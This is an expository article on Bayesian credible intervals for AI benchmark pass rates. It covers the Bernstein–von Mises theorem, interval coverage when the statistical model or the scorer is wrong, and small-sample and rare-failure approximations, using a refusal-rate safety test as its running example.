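# Bernstein–von Mises approximations and credible intervals for AI benchmark pass rates when the evaluation model is wrong

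## What does an interval around a pass rate claim?

Bayesian analysts express what they know about an unknown number as a probability distribution. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives conditions under which, as data accumulate, this distribution approaches a normal (bell-shaped) curve close to the true number. Under those conditions, ranges calculated from the curve also have approximately the right coverage; for example, a 95% range contains the true number about 95% of the time.

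Evaluators rely on this result, mostly without naming it, when they put a Bayesian interval around a benchmark score. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the responses, and the usual score is the share that the model passes. A model that passes 190 of 200 might pass 186 or 194 of another 200 of the same sort, so reporting "95%" alone suggests more precision than the test provides. Scores without intervals are still the norm. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. Some government evaluators do use Bayesian intervals. For example, *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, produces a full probability distribution for each model's performance, with a 95% interval.

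What such an interval claims depends on choices that seldom appear next to the number.

### From passes to a posterior

An *item* is one question, prompt or task. An *attempt* is one run of the model on an item. A model may pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next, because most language models generate text partly at random. The *scorer* turns each response into a pass or a fail, and can be an answer key, a program, a person or another language model. The *scored pass rate* is the probability that the scorer records a pass. The *true pass rate*, written θ, is the probability that the model really passes, and the failure rate is 1 − θ.

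Suppose a safety test consists of 200 harmful requests, such as requests for help with a poisoning, and a refusal counts as a pass. The evaluator sends each request to the model once, and the scorer records 190 refusals.

A Bayesian analysis of this result starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes θ before the data come in. A common choice is the Beta(1,1) distribution, which treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The analyst then needs a *likelihood*, the probability of the observed results for each possible value of θ. If n items each have the same probability θ of a pass, and no result affects any other, a particular sequence with s passes has probability

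θ^s (1 − θ)^(n−s).

Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1. The outcome is the *posterior*, the distribution of θ after the data. A Beta(a, b) distribution has a density proportional to θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1), so with a flat prior the posterior is exactly

Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s).

The posterior mean is (s + 1)/(n + 2), the pass rate the evaluator would have observed with one extra pass and one extra failure. For 190 refusals in 200 requests, the posterior is Beta(191, 11), with a mean of 94.6% and a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. Cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end leaves a 95% *credible interval* from 91.0% to 97.2%. Given the prior, the likelihood and the data, θ lies in that range with probability 95%.

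With a *confidence interval*, by contrast, the 95% describes the procedure. If the evaluator repeated the whole test many times and computed a new interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain θ. The textbook interval is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 92.0% to 98.0% for the same 190 refusals. People often read confidence intervals as credible intervals, and Arawjo's software, for simplicity, labels some credible intervals "confidence intervals".

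*Coverage* is the share of repeated evaluations in which an interval contains the quantity it is meant to contain. It can be measured for both confidence and credible intervals, although only a confidence interval is defined by its coverage. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured it for both in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 values of θ at random, simulated 200 test results for each value at each of four benchmark sizes from 3 to 100 items, and counted how often each method's interval contained the θ that generated the data. At 100 items, the textbook 95% confidence interval contained θ only 92.5% of the time. The coverage of the Beta posterior's interval was close to its stated level at every size.

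Part of that success follows from the design. Bowyer and colleagues drew θ from the same flat distribution that the Bayesian analysis uses as its prior, though they also ran versions with other distributions. When the prior and likelihood both match the process that generates the data, the interval has a 95% posterior probability of containing θ for every possible data set, so its average coverage over all data sets must also be 95%. But an evaluator testing one model faces a single value of θ, and that argument doesn't guarantee 95% coverage at any particular value. At θ = 95% with 200 items, the Beta interval contains θ in 94.7% of repeated tests, which is close enough for practical purposes. There is a long-running dispute over whether a Bayesian should care about this figure, but most people who read a benchmark report will assume that a 95% interval is right about 95% of the time.

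The calculation assumes that items are independent, that they all share one pass probability, and that the scorer is always right. Independence fails if twenty of the requests are rewordings of a single template, since a model that fails one will probably fail the rest. It can also fail when the model carries information over from one task to the next. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, defend assuming independence for tests that open a new session for every task, but say that agents with memory or long shared contexts need a different statistical model. Items in almost any benchmark also differ in difficulty, so they don't share one pass probability. How much this matters depends on what the interval is used for.

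### One posterior, three targets

The *target* is the exact quantity an interval should contain. "The model's refusal rate" could mean at least three quantities in the safety test.

It could mean the rate on these 200 requests and no others. Suppose the model refuses 180 of them on every attempt and refuses each of the remaining 20 half the time. Its refusal rate on the list is then 95%. When the evaluator runs the list again, only those 20 requests can change the score, and the number of refusals varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2.2. The Beta posterior treats all 200 requests as tosses of one biased coin, which would give a standard deviation of 3.1. So the interval is too wide for this target, and over repeated runs it contains the list's true rate 99.3% of the time. If the model gave the same response every time, a single run would settle the rate on the list completely,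 and an interval from 91.0% to 97.2% would express doubt about a number the evaluator already had. (Few hosted models are that steady. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, warns that outputs vary even with random sampling switched off, for instance because of how a provider batches requests.)

The phrase could also mean the rate over a whole population of harmful requests, with the 200 as a random sample. Suppose the population has the same make-up: the model always refuses 90% of the requests and refuses the other 10% half the time. Repeating the evaluation now means drawing a new list. Some lists will contain more of the difficult requests than others, and this extra variation raises the standard deviation to 3.1 refusals, which is what the Beta posterior assumes. Coverage is the 94.7% given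 above. The differences in difficulty don't affect coverage here, because a single attempt at a randomly chosen request produces a refusal with probability 95%, whatever mix of difficulties produces that average.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), name these two targets in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. They call performance on the fixed list "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all potential items of a similar kind "generalized accuracy". They tested 22 language models on three public benchmarks. According to NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, the usual interval around a simple average is valid for generalized accuracy but wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models may differ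 significantly in benchmark accuracy even though the data can't show a difference in generalized accuracy. An evaluator who doesn't specify which accuracy they are comparing can therefore conclude from the same results either that two models differ or that the data can't separate them.

More attempts per item reduce uncertainty about the list more than uncertainty about the population. In the refusal example, unlimited attempts at the same 200 requests would remove all uncertainty about the list. The standard error for the population would fall only from 1.5 percentage points to 1.1, because there would still be sampling error from the choice of requests.

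The interval also requires a defined population and a random sample from it, and benchmarks rarely have either. Safety researchers who write 200 harmful requests do not sample them from the messages that malicious users send. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a software engineering term, *operational profile*, for the distribution of inputs a system receives in actual use. They argue that benchmark accuracy is not a substitute for reliability when the benchmark's mix of inputs differs from that profile. In the safety test, the 94.7% coverage therefore applies to requests like the ones on the list, and extends to next month's traffic only if someone has shown that the traffic resembles the list.

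Finally, "refusal rate" could mean the rate of real refusals, which is presumably what anyone worried about poisonings wants to know. Suppose the scorer is a language model that counts any response opening with an apology as a refusal, even if the harmful instructions follow. It records a refusal rate of 95%, while the tested model really refuses 90% of the time. The posterior is the same Beta distribution as before, since it depends only on the recorded counts. Its interval contains the real refusal rate in about 30% of repeated evaluations. With 2,000 requests, the coverage would be practically zero because the interval would shrink around 95%, far from 90%.

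So the same calculation on the same results has coverage of 99.3%, 94.7% or 30%, depending on which quantity the reader takes the interval to estimate. Readers can't tell from the printed interval which of these figures applies.

### What official guidance asks for

Government bodies now broadly agree that evaluators should report uncertainty. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the network behind the NAAIMES guide, consists of the European Union and nine countries, including the United Kingdom and the United States. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which summarises the members' discussions from February 2026, calls uncertainty estimates "critical for statistical validity". It also records agreement that evaluators should fix their objectives before testing and state the uncertainties explicitly whenever they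 use results to support claims about the real world. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI safety institute also lists uncertainty, limitations and potential sources of error among the things evaluators should report.

The NAAIMES guide followed in July 2026, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents it as the network's first best-practice document. The guide covers intervals only briefly, recommending that results carry "appropriate uncertainty quantification", such as standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals. It gives more guidance on what the reported number means. It recommends that evaluators define precisely what they are measuring, state what they have left out, and document how they combine several attempts at one item, since that choice changes the quantity measured.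 When a language model does the scoring, the guide recommends checking its scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

The guide mainly covers capability tests. It excludes refusal testing, evaluations of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't cover the safety test above, although the statistical problem is the same.

In announcing the work by Keller and colleagues, NIST argues that evaluators should state which measure of accuracy they use, adopt a statistical model for the results, and disclose its assumptions. Keller and colleagues note that some current methods give invalid uncertainty estimates or rest on unrecognised assumptions. NIST has also drafted a broader set of voluntary practices, AI 800-2, on which the NAAIMES guide builds. The draft includes a part on analysing and reporting results, and NIST opened it to public comment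 until 31 March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

An evaluator could follow the NAAIMES sentence on uncertainty by printing "95%, credible interval 91.0% to 97.2%" without resolving any of the ambiguities in the previous section. A more useful report would name the scorer, explain that 95% is the rate at which it recorded refusals with one attempt per request, and describe the pool of requests that the interval refers to and from which the evaluator drew the list at random. If the list was not drawn at random, the evaluator should state that too. These details would take perhaps two more sentences and give the reader something to check.

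### Shape, width and centre

An interval can go wrong for different reasons, which need different fixes, so it helps to ask three separate questions about any posterior.

The Beta(191, 11) posterior is not quite Gaussian. Its 95% interval reaches 3.5 percentage points below the mean but only 2.7 above it, because θ cannot exceed 100% and the posterior has a longer tail on the lower side. This asymmetry shrinks as the number of items grows.

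An interval has the right width if the posterior's spread matches how much the estimate would vary if someone repeated the evaluation. For the rate on the fixed list, the spread was about 1.4 times too large. Rewordings of a single template tend to make intervals too narrow instead, which is more dangerous in a safety test. Adding more items of the same kind narrows the posterior, but it stays too wide or too narrow by the same factor.

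The interval can also be centred on the wrong value. With the scorer that could mistake apologies for refusals, the posterior was centred about five points above the real refusal rate. A larger benchmark makes this error worse because the interval narrows around the wrong value. A posterior can be perfectly normal in shape and still have the wrong width and centre.

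## What does the Bernstein–von Mises theorem prove when the model is right?

According to the classical Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior's shape, width and centre all become correct as the number of items grows, if the likelihood is the one that produced the data. For a benchmark, the binomial likelihood is right if the items are a random sample, each item gets one independent attempt, and the scorer makes no errors. Every result is then a pass with the same probability θ₀, the true value of θ.

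### The statement

The theorem compares the posterior with a normal distribution centred on an *efficient* estimate of θ. An estimate is efficient if its large-sample variance is as small as any well-behaved estimate can achieve. The maximum likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes the observed data most probable, is usually efficient. For pass/fail data, it is the observed share of passes, s/n.

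The variance of the normal distribution is 1/(nI), where I is the *Fisher information*, a measure of how sharply one observation discriminates between nearby values of θ. To calculate it for a single item, take the logarithm of the probability of the result, which is log θ for a pass and log(1 − θ) for a failure, and differentiate with respect to θ. Statisticians call this derivative the *score*, which has nothing to do with a benchmark score. It equals 1/θ after a pass and −1/(1 − θ) after a failure. At the true θ it averages zero, and its variance is

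V = 1/θ + 1/(1 − θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ)).

The *curvature* D, the expected value of the second derivative with its sign reversed, has the same value. In a correct model, V and D are equal under mild smoothness conditions, and their common value is the Fisher information. At a pass rate of 80%, it is 6.25 per item. For 200 items the total is 1,250, so the variance is 1/1,250 and the standard deviation is 2.8 percentage points.

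For pass/fail data, then, the theorem reads:

posterior of θ ≈ Normal(s/n, θ₀(1 − θ₀)/n).

In practice nobody knows θ₀, but putting s/n in its place in the variance makes no difference in the limit.

The "≈" refers to *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to the same set of values B:

distance = sup over B of |P(B) − Q(B)|.

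(Szabó and van der Vaart's 2023 lecture notes, *Bayesian Statistics*, use twice this quantity.) If the distance is 0.01, the probabilities that the posterior and the normal curve give to any range of θ differ by at most one percentage point. The posterior depends on the data, so the distance varies from one evaluation to the next. According to the theorem, the chance that it exceeds any fixed positive amount tends to zero as n grows.

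Szabó and van der Vaart illustrate this with simulated data that have a success probability of one third. They plot three posteriors for each sample size of 10, 25 and 100. The curves become narrower and more symmetric as the sample size increases. At any one sample size, they have roughly the same width but lie in different places because each simulation produced a different number of successes.

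### From Laplace to Le Cam

Pierre-Simon Laplace found the pass/fail case in 1774. Fischer (2025), in *Early Highlights in the History of the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem*, describes how Laplace started from a uniform prior, expanded the logarithm of the likelihood around the observed pass rate s/n, and neglected a remainder of order nz³ at distance z from that point. He gave an approximation for large n but did not prove a limit theorem in the modern sense. He never used a non-uniform prior in problems of this kind. Fischer suggests this was because Laplace regarded partial knowledge as the result of earlier observations, which had themselves started from total ignorance.

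Sergei Bernstein proved the result rigorously, for a general prior, in his probability lectures at Kharkiv. A students' association published the lecture notes in 1917, but they remained almost unknown outside Russia. Richard von Mises published his own proof in 1919, extended the result to data with more than two possible outcomes, and systematically compared it with the central limit theorem, the corresponding result for averages.

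Bernstein's student Jerzy Neyman, who later became a committed frequentist, showed in 1930 that Bayesian and frequentist tests give nearly the same numbers in large samples, despite their different meanings. Neyman's doctoral student Lucien Le Cam proved a general version in 1953 and apparently named the theorem. *A deterministic and computable Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2019) credits the first rigorous proof to Joseph Doob in 1949. That is hard to reconcile with Fischer's step-by-step reconstruction of Bernstein's argument, at least for pass/fail data.

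### The derivation for passes and failures

The logarithm of the likelihood for s passes in n items is

ℓ(θ) = s log θ + (n − s) log(1 − θ).

Its slope is zero at θ = s/n. Write p for this observed share. The second derivative there is −n/(p(1 − p)), and a Taylor expansion around p gives

ℓ(p + z) = ℓ(p) − n z² / (2p(1 − p)) + n(1 − 2p) z³ / (3p²(1 − p)²) + …

If the expansion stopped at the z² term, the likelihood would be exactly proportional to a normal curve with centre p and variance p(1 − p)/n. The proof must therefore show that the later terms become negligible as n grows.

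Since the squared term carries a factor of n, the likelihood is already negligible at any distance much larger than 1/√n from the peak. The natural step is to measure distance in those units, by writing z = h/√n. Then nz² becomes h², while nz³ becomes h³/√n:

ℓ(p + h/√n) − ℓ(p) = −h² / (2p(1 − p)) + (1 − 2p) h³ / (3p²(1 − p)² √n) + …

The squared term no longer depends on n. The cubic term, which makes the posterior lopsided, shrinks like 1/√n, and the term after it shrinks like 1/n. With a hundred times as many items, the cubic term is a tenth of the size. It is zero at p = 50%, where the likelihood is symmetric, and becomes large when p is close to 0 or 1.

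A Taylor expansion is only reliable near p, so a proof also has to deal with values of θ further away. Bernstein cut the range at a distance proportional to n^(−5/12) on each side of p. This distance is large enough compared with 1/√n that nearly all of the normal curve lies inside the cut, but small enough that the cubic term still tends to zero there. Beyond the cut, the likelihood keeps falling and is at most about exp(−n^(1/6)) times its peak value, so the total weight there becomes negligible.

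The posterior density is proportional to the prior density at p + h/√n times the likelihood. As n grows, the values of θ with appreciable likelihood lie in a shrinking interval around θ₀, where a continuous prior density is almost constant. If the prior density is positive at θ₀, this nearly constant factor cancels when Bayes' rule divides by the total.

The prior's influence can fade slowly. Suppose one evaluator uses the flat prior and another, who expects a pass rate around 50%, uses a Beta(10,10) prior. After 160 passes in 200 items, their posterior means are 79.7% and 77.3%, a gap of about 0.9 posterior standard deviations. After 16,000 passes in 20,000 items, the gap is about 0.1 standard deviations. The theorem guarantees that the effect of the second evaluator's prior vanishes as the number of items grows, but many benchmarks are small enough that it still visibly shifts the interval.

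### Where the coverage comes from

Everything so far concerns the posterior for one set of results, but coverage depends on how much the posterior's centre varies across many evaluations.

If the evaluator drew a fresh sample of n items each time, s/n would vary around θ₀ with variance θ₀(1 − θ₀)/n. By the central limit theorem, this variation is approximately normal. The posterior has the same variance, so its 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard deviations on either side of s/n. The interval contains θ₀ when s/n lands within 1.96 standard deviations of θ₀, which happens in about 95% of evaluations.

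These two variances are not obviously equal, but they agree because V = D. The posterior variance describes uncertainty about θ with the data held fixed, while the sampling variance describes how much the posterior's peak would vary across datasets with θ held fixed. The posterior variance depends only on the curvature D and is 1/(nD). The peak's distance from θ₀ is roughly the sum of the n scores divided by nD. That sum has variance nV, so the peak has variance V/(nD²), which is also 1/(nD) when V = D.

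Miller (2021), in *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors*, proves a general result: credible sets reach their stated coverage in the limit if the estimate and the posterior, both suitably rescaled, have normal limits with the same covariance, and the sets converge to a stable shape.

A posterior can be close to normal and still give credible intervals with the wrong coverage. If an evaluator accidentally pastes every result into the data file twice, 160 passes in 200 items become 320 in 400. The new posterior is even closer to normal and still peaks at 80%. Its standard deviation is 2.0 points, but the observed pass rate has a standard deviation of 2.8 points across repeated evaluations, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true pass rate only about 83% of the time.

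The matching variances also explain why statisticians use the word "efficient" here. Castillo (2024), in *Bayesian nonparametric statistics*, points out that in the limit, the credible interval between two posterior quantiles is a confidence interval of the smallest possible length. So with a correct model and plenty of data, the Bayesian analysis loses neither coverage nor precision.

This guarantee covers the usual interval, which cuts off equal probability at each end. Szabó and van der Vaart warn that it doesn't extend to every set with 95% posterior probability. For example, removing the single value 80% from the usual interval leaves a set that still has 95% posterior probability, because a continuous posterior gives zero probability to any single value. Yet if the true pass rate is exactly 80%, the set never contains it, so its coverage is zero.

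### The conditions

Much the same argument works for data other than passes and failures. What it needs is *local asymptotic normality*: within a distance of order 1/√n from the truth, the log-likelihood looks like a parabola with random tilt and fixed curvature. In symbols,

log-likelihood at θ₀ + h/√n, minus log-likelihood at θ₀ = hΔ − ½h²I + a remainder that tends to zero,

where Δ is the sum of the n scores at θ₀, divided by √n. In large samples Δ is approximately normal with mean zero and variance I. The right-hand side, without its remainder, is also what an analyst would get from a single measurement of h, equal to Δ/I, with normal error of variance 1/I. In effect, n complicated observations come to resemble one measurement from a bell curve. With the prior now effectively flat, the posterior for h is normal with mean Δ/I and variance 1/I. For pass/fail data Δ/I is exactly √n(s/n −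 θ₀), which puts the centre back at s/n.

Besides a correct model for independent observations, the theorem has these conditions:

- The number of parameters stays fixed as n grows. This excludes a model that adds a new difficulty parameter for every new item.
- The true value lies inside the permitted range, not on its edge. This excludes a model that passes every item in the population. It also excludes one that truly guesses at 25% on four-option questions, if the analyst has ruled out pass rates below 25%.
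- Different parameter values give different distributions of the data (*identifiability*). This excludes an attempt to learn both the true pass rate and the scorer's error rates from recorded passes alone, since many combinations produce the same recorded rate.
- The model is locally asymptotically normal with positive Fisher information. This excludes likelihoods with a sudden edge. If task times are uniform between zero and an unknown maximum, for instance, the likelihood for the maximum drops straight to zero below the longest time observed.
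- The prior density is continuous and positive at the truth. This excludes a prior confined to pass rates above 90% when the true rate is 80%, because no amount of data can restore a value to which the prior gave no chance.

When the range of parameters is unbounded, Szabó and van der Vaart also require tests that reliably distinguish θ₀ from distant values. A pass rate meets this requirement, because comparing s/n with θ₀ is such a test. Their version needs only a first derivative, in a suitable average sense, although the Taylor argument appears to use three derivatives. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, mentions versions for some of the excluded cases, namely parameters on the boundary and models in which the limit is exponential, but these versions do not justify a normal interval.

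For independent passes and failures with a single unknown rate, most of the listed conditions hold automatically, because the binomial model is smooth, has one parameter, and gives a different distribution for every θ. The remaining conditions are that the true rate is neither 0 nor 1 and that the prior allows for that rate. All of these conditions presuppose a correct model, and that assumption is the hard one for an evaluator to justify.

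### A case with 160 passes in 200 items

With a flat prior, 160 passes in 200 items give a Beta(161, 41) posterior. The normal approximation to this posterior has mean 160/200 = 0.8 and variance 0.8 × 0.2/200.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, Beta(161,41) | 79.7% | 2.82 points | 73.9% to 84.9% |
| Normal approximation | 80.0% | 2.83 points | 74.5% to 85.5% |

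The intervals have almost the same length, but the exact one sits about half a percentage point lower. This shift comes from the cubic and higher-order terms, not from the flat prior, because the exact posterior also peaks at 80%. The exact density is about 25% higher than the normal curve two standard deviations below the peak and about 30% lower two standard deviations above it.

The total variation distance between the two distributions is about 0.03. They differ by nearly that much in the probability that θ is below 80%, which is 52.8% under the exact posterior and 50% under the normal curve. This hardly matters for most purposes, but it could matter to an evaluator who requires the lower end of the interval to exceed 74%, since the model would pass with the normal interval and fail with the exact one.

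The exact Beta interval and the normal interval both have coverage close to the stated level. If the true pass rate is 80% and the evaluator repeatedly draws 200 items, the Beta interval contains it in 95.8% of evaluations and the normal interval in 94.1%. *Semiparametric posterior limits* (2013) suggests from a simulation that the theorem's conclusions become reliable with several hundred to several thousand independent observations. At a pass rate of 80%, 200 items are nearly enough.

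## When is the Gaussian approximation accurate for few items or rare failures?

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem doesn't give a minimum number of items for the Gaussian approximation to be accurate. Two hundred were nearly enough at a pass rate of 80%, but many benchmarks are smaller. Bowyer and colleagues mention AIME, with 15 competition mathematics problems, and FrontierMath, whose roughly 300 problems fall into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Good models also pass far more than 80% of the items on many tests.

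If the binomial model is exactly right, the accuracy of the Gaussian approximation depends less on the number of items than on the number of failures or passes, whichever is smaller.

### Skewness and the number of failures

The Beta posterior differs from a normal curve mainly by being lopsided. *Skewness* measures this: it is the average cubed distance from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is zero for a normal curve and negative when the longer tail is on the left. If the model passes a share p of n items, the skewness of the posterior is approximately

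2(1 − 2p) / √(np(1 − p)).

The posterior's skewness comes from the cubic term in the Taylor expansion of the log-likelihood and shrinks at the same rate, 1/√n. When the model passes nearly every item, np(1 − p) is close to the number of failures k, so the skewness is about −2/√k and hardly depends on n. With a flat prior, ten failures in 200 items give a skewness of −0.55, and ten failures in 20,000 items give −0.60.

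The total variation distance between the posterior and the normal curve is roughly 0.13 times the size of the posterior's skewness. With 200 items, the distance is about 0.03 for 160 passes and 0.08 for 190. For a distance of 0.03, an evaluator would need about 1,500 items at a pass rate of 95%, 8,600 at 99% and 89,000 at 99.9%.

Durante, Pozza and Szabo (2023), in *Skewed Bernstein-von Mises theorem and skew-modal approximations*, show that the distance between the posterior and its Gaussian approximation is of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, and that it cannot shrink any faster if the posterior is asymmetric around its peak.

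Most of the error that matters in practice is in the tails. For 190 refusals in 200 requests, the normal approximation gives a 95% interval from 92.0% to 98.0%, with 2.5% of the probability on each side. The exact posterior puts 6.5% below that interval and only 0.2% above it. An evaluator who uses the normal approximation to estimate the probability that the refusal rate is below 92% therefore gets less than half the correct value.

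The two errors partly cancel, which makes the problem easy to overlook. The normal interval still contains 93.2% of the exact posterior probability. At 160 passes in 200 the cancellation is almost complete, with 3.7% below the interval, 1.4% above it and 94.9% inside. Durante and colleagues prove more generally that the normal curve is as accurate as their improved approximation on sets that are symmetric about the centre. But safety thresholds are usually one-sided, so the errors don't cancel for them.

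### Adding skewness to the limit

The improved approximation keeps the cubic term that the classical theorem discards. Let t be the distance from the posterior's peak in standard deviations, and let γ be the skewness from the formula above. For a single pass rate with a flat prior, one version of the approximation is

density of t ≈ 2 φ(t) Φ(0.21 γ t³),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

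This correction comes from the Taylor expansion, which multiplies the normal density by exp(γt³/6), or about 1 + γt³/6 when the exponent is small. The factor 2Φ(0.21γt³) has the same first-order expansion, since 0.21 is √(2π)/12 rounded. Because Φ(x) + Φ(−x) = 1, the factor removes at +t whatever probability it adds at −t, so the total stays at exactly 1. The density can't be negative because Φ is never negative. Older corrections add polynomial terms to the normal density and can produce negative probabilities.

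For 160 passes in 200, the exact probability that θ is below 80% is 52.8%. The skewed curve gives 52.7%, while the normal curve gives 50%. For 190 passes, the exact probability that θ is below 95% is 57.7%, and the skewed curve gives 56.4%. Durante and colleagues prove that the skewed curve's error is of order 1/n, again up to logarithmic factors.

Their simulations used exponentially distributed data and averaged results over 50 datasets. The normal approximation needed 55 observations to match the total variation distance that the skewed one reached with 10, and 2,470 to match what it reached with 100. For the posterior mean, the normal approximation needed only 15 observations to match the skewed one's accuracy with 10, but 2,280 to match its accuracy with 100.

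Neither approximation is necessary for a single pass rate, because standard software computes Beta quantiles directly. The correction is more useful in models whose posterior has no simple formula, but even there it needs plenty of data for each parameter. The error bound of Durante and colleagues grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so it vanishes only if that number stays well below the cube root of n, which is 10 for a benchmark of 1,000 items.

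### Coverage on small benchmarks

To test coverage directly, Bowyer and colleagues compared five kinds of interval for independent items:

- The *Wald interval* is the textbook confidence interval described earlier.
- The *bootstrap interval* comes from resampling the observed results with replacement, here 10,000 times, and taking the middle 95% of the resulting averages.
- The *Wilson interval* contains every θ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated from that θ instead of from the data.
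- The *Clopper–Pearson interval* contains every θ that an exact binomial test does not reject. Its coverage is at least 95% at every θ.
- The *Beta interval* runs between two quantiles of the posterior under a flat prior.

They ran all five on the simulated datasets described earlier, 80,000 in total with 3 to 100 items each. They computed intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%. Repeating everything with five random seeds gave standard errors of about 0.1 percentage points or less for the coverage figures. (A separate experiment dealt with related items.)

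The Wald and bootstrap intervals fell well short of their stated coverage, most of all on the smallest benchmarks. Other methods reached the same coverage with narrower intervals. The Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to their stated coverage at every benchmark size. Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

The Wald interval fails because the observed pass rate determines both its centre and its width. With a true pass rate of 95% and 200 items, the expected number of failures is ten. If only five occur, the interval is centred too high and narrows to ±2.2 points, whereas if 15 occur, it is centred too low but widens to ±3.7 points. The Wald interval therefore lies entirely above the true pass rate more often (6.2% of evaluations) than entirely below it (1.2%). For the Beta interval these figures are 0.9% and 4.4%, so when it misses, it usually understates the pass rate.

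With one to three failures, the upper end of the Wald interval exceeds 100% on any benchmark of 15 items or more. With no failures, the interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in published results from a 20-question test of tool use.

As noted earlier, the Beta interval's average coverage was guaranteed to be correct in the simulations. To check how much this mattered, Bowyer and colleagues also drew true rates from distributions concentrated around 50%, 83% and 17%, while keeping the flat prior for the analysis. The Beta intervals became somewhat too wide with few items, but this excess width shrank fairly quickly as items were added. The results were much the same with true rates fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%, using 3,000 datasets for each.

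These checks are reassuring for middling pass rates, but they stop at 95%. Binomial probabilities give the exact coverage at any rate. For 200 items and nominal 95% intervals:

| True pass rate | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Beta, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94.1% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| 95% | 92.6% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 94.7% |
| 99% | 86.5% | 94.8% | 98.4% | 94.8% |
| 99.9% | 18.1% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 81.9% |

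At a true pass rate of 99.9%, the model passes all 200 items in 82% of evaluations, and each time the Wald interval contains only 100% and misses the true rate. The Beta interval misses less often, but if the model fails one item, the interval stops at 99.88%, just short of the true rate. The Wilson interval has a similar problem at a true rate of 99.92%, where its coverage is only 85%. Coverage jumps as the true rate changes because the number of failures must be a whole number, and the jumps are largest when there are very few failures.

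Arawjo reports each method's worst-case coverage as well as its average, since an average can hide poor coverage in some settings. The simulations cover 15 to 100 items, with 2,000 replicates for single-sample intervals, and use synthetic results and random subsets of real benchmark results. Bootstrap intervals were overconfident in nearly every setting. For a single pass rate, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

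Arawjo and Bowyer et al. disagree more about comparing two models on the same items. Bowyer et al. favour a Bayesian method, but in Arawjo's simulations a simple adjusted formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage, and the Bayesian method deteriorated beyond about 125 items. The problem may be the computation rather than the Bayesian model. The method draws 10,000 parameter values from the prior and reweights them by the likelihood, so fewer draws fall near the posterior as it narrows with more items.

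### A different limit for rare failures

When failures are rare, a Gamma distribution describes the posterior better than a normal one does. Write f for the failure rate, 1 − θ, and give it a Beta(a, b) prior. After k failures in n items, the posterior density of f is proportional to

f^(a+k−1) (1 − f)^(b+n−k−1).

Now let x = nf, the number of failures to expect in another test of the same size. If k stays fixed while n grows, (1 − x/n)^(b+n−k−1) tends to e^(−x). The density of x therefore tends to a multiple of

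x^(a+k−1) e^(−x),

which is the *Gamma(a + k, 1)* distribution. Its skewness is 2/√(a + k), which stays the same however large n becomes.

The prior also keeps its influence in the limit, because although the parameter b disappears, a remains and is added to the failure count k. A flat prior has a = 1. *Jeffreys' prior*, another common default, has density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information; for a pass rate it is Beta(½, ½), so a = ½. This difference of half a failure hardly matters if the test produced 100 failures, but if it produced none, a + k comes entirely from the prior.

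Keeping the number of failures k fixed as the number of items n grows assumes that the failure rate falls in proportion to 1/n, but a single model's failure rate doesn't depend on the size of the benchmark. If that rate is above zero, failures accumulate as n grows, and the posterior eventually becomes approximately normal. For a large test with a handful of failures, however, the Gamma limit is much closer to the posterior than the normal approximation is.

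The table compares 95% upper bounds on nf. Each bound is the value that nf falls below with 95% posterior probability, and dividing it by n gives the bound on the failure rate f. The normal column uses k + 1.645√k.

| Failures seen | Gamma, flat prior | Gamma, Jeffreys' prior | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.92 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 3.91 | 2.64 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 7.03 | 5.85 |
| 10 | 16.96 | 16.34 | 15.20 |
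| 30 | 40.69 | 40.12 | 39.01 |
| 100 | 118.1 | 117.5 | 116.4 |

With ten failures, the normal bound is still about 10% below the flat-prior bound, whether the test had 1,000 items or a million. The flat-prior bound is 4% higher than the Jeffreys bound with ten failures and 56% higher with none.

### No failures in 300 requests

Suppose a model refuses all of 300 harmful requests. The Wald interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if the evaluator had proved that the model never complies. With a flat prior, the posterior for the failure rate is Beta(1, 301), and its 95% upper bound is

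1 − 0.05^(1/301) = 0.99%.

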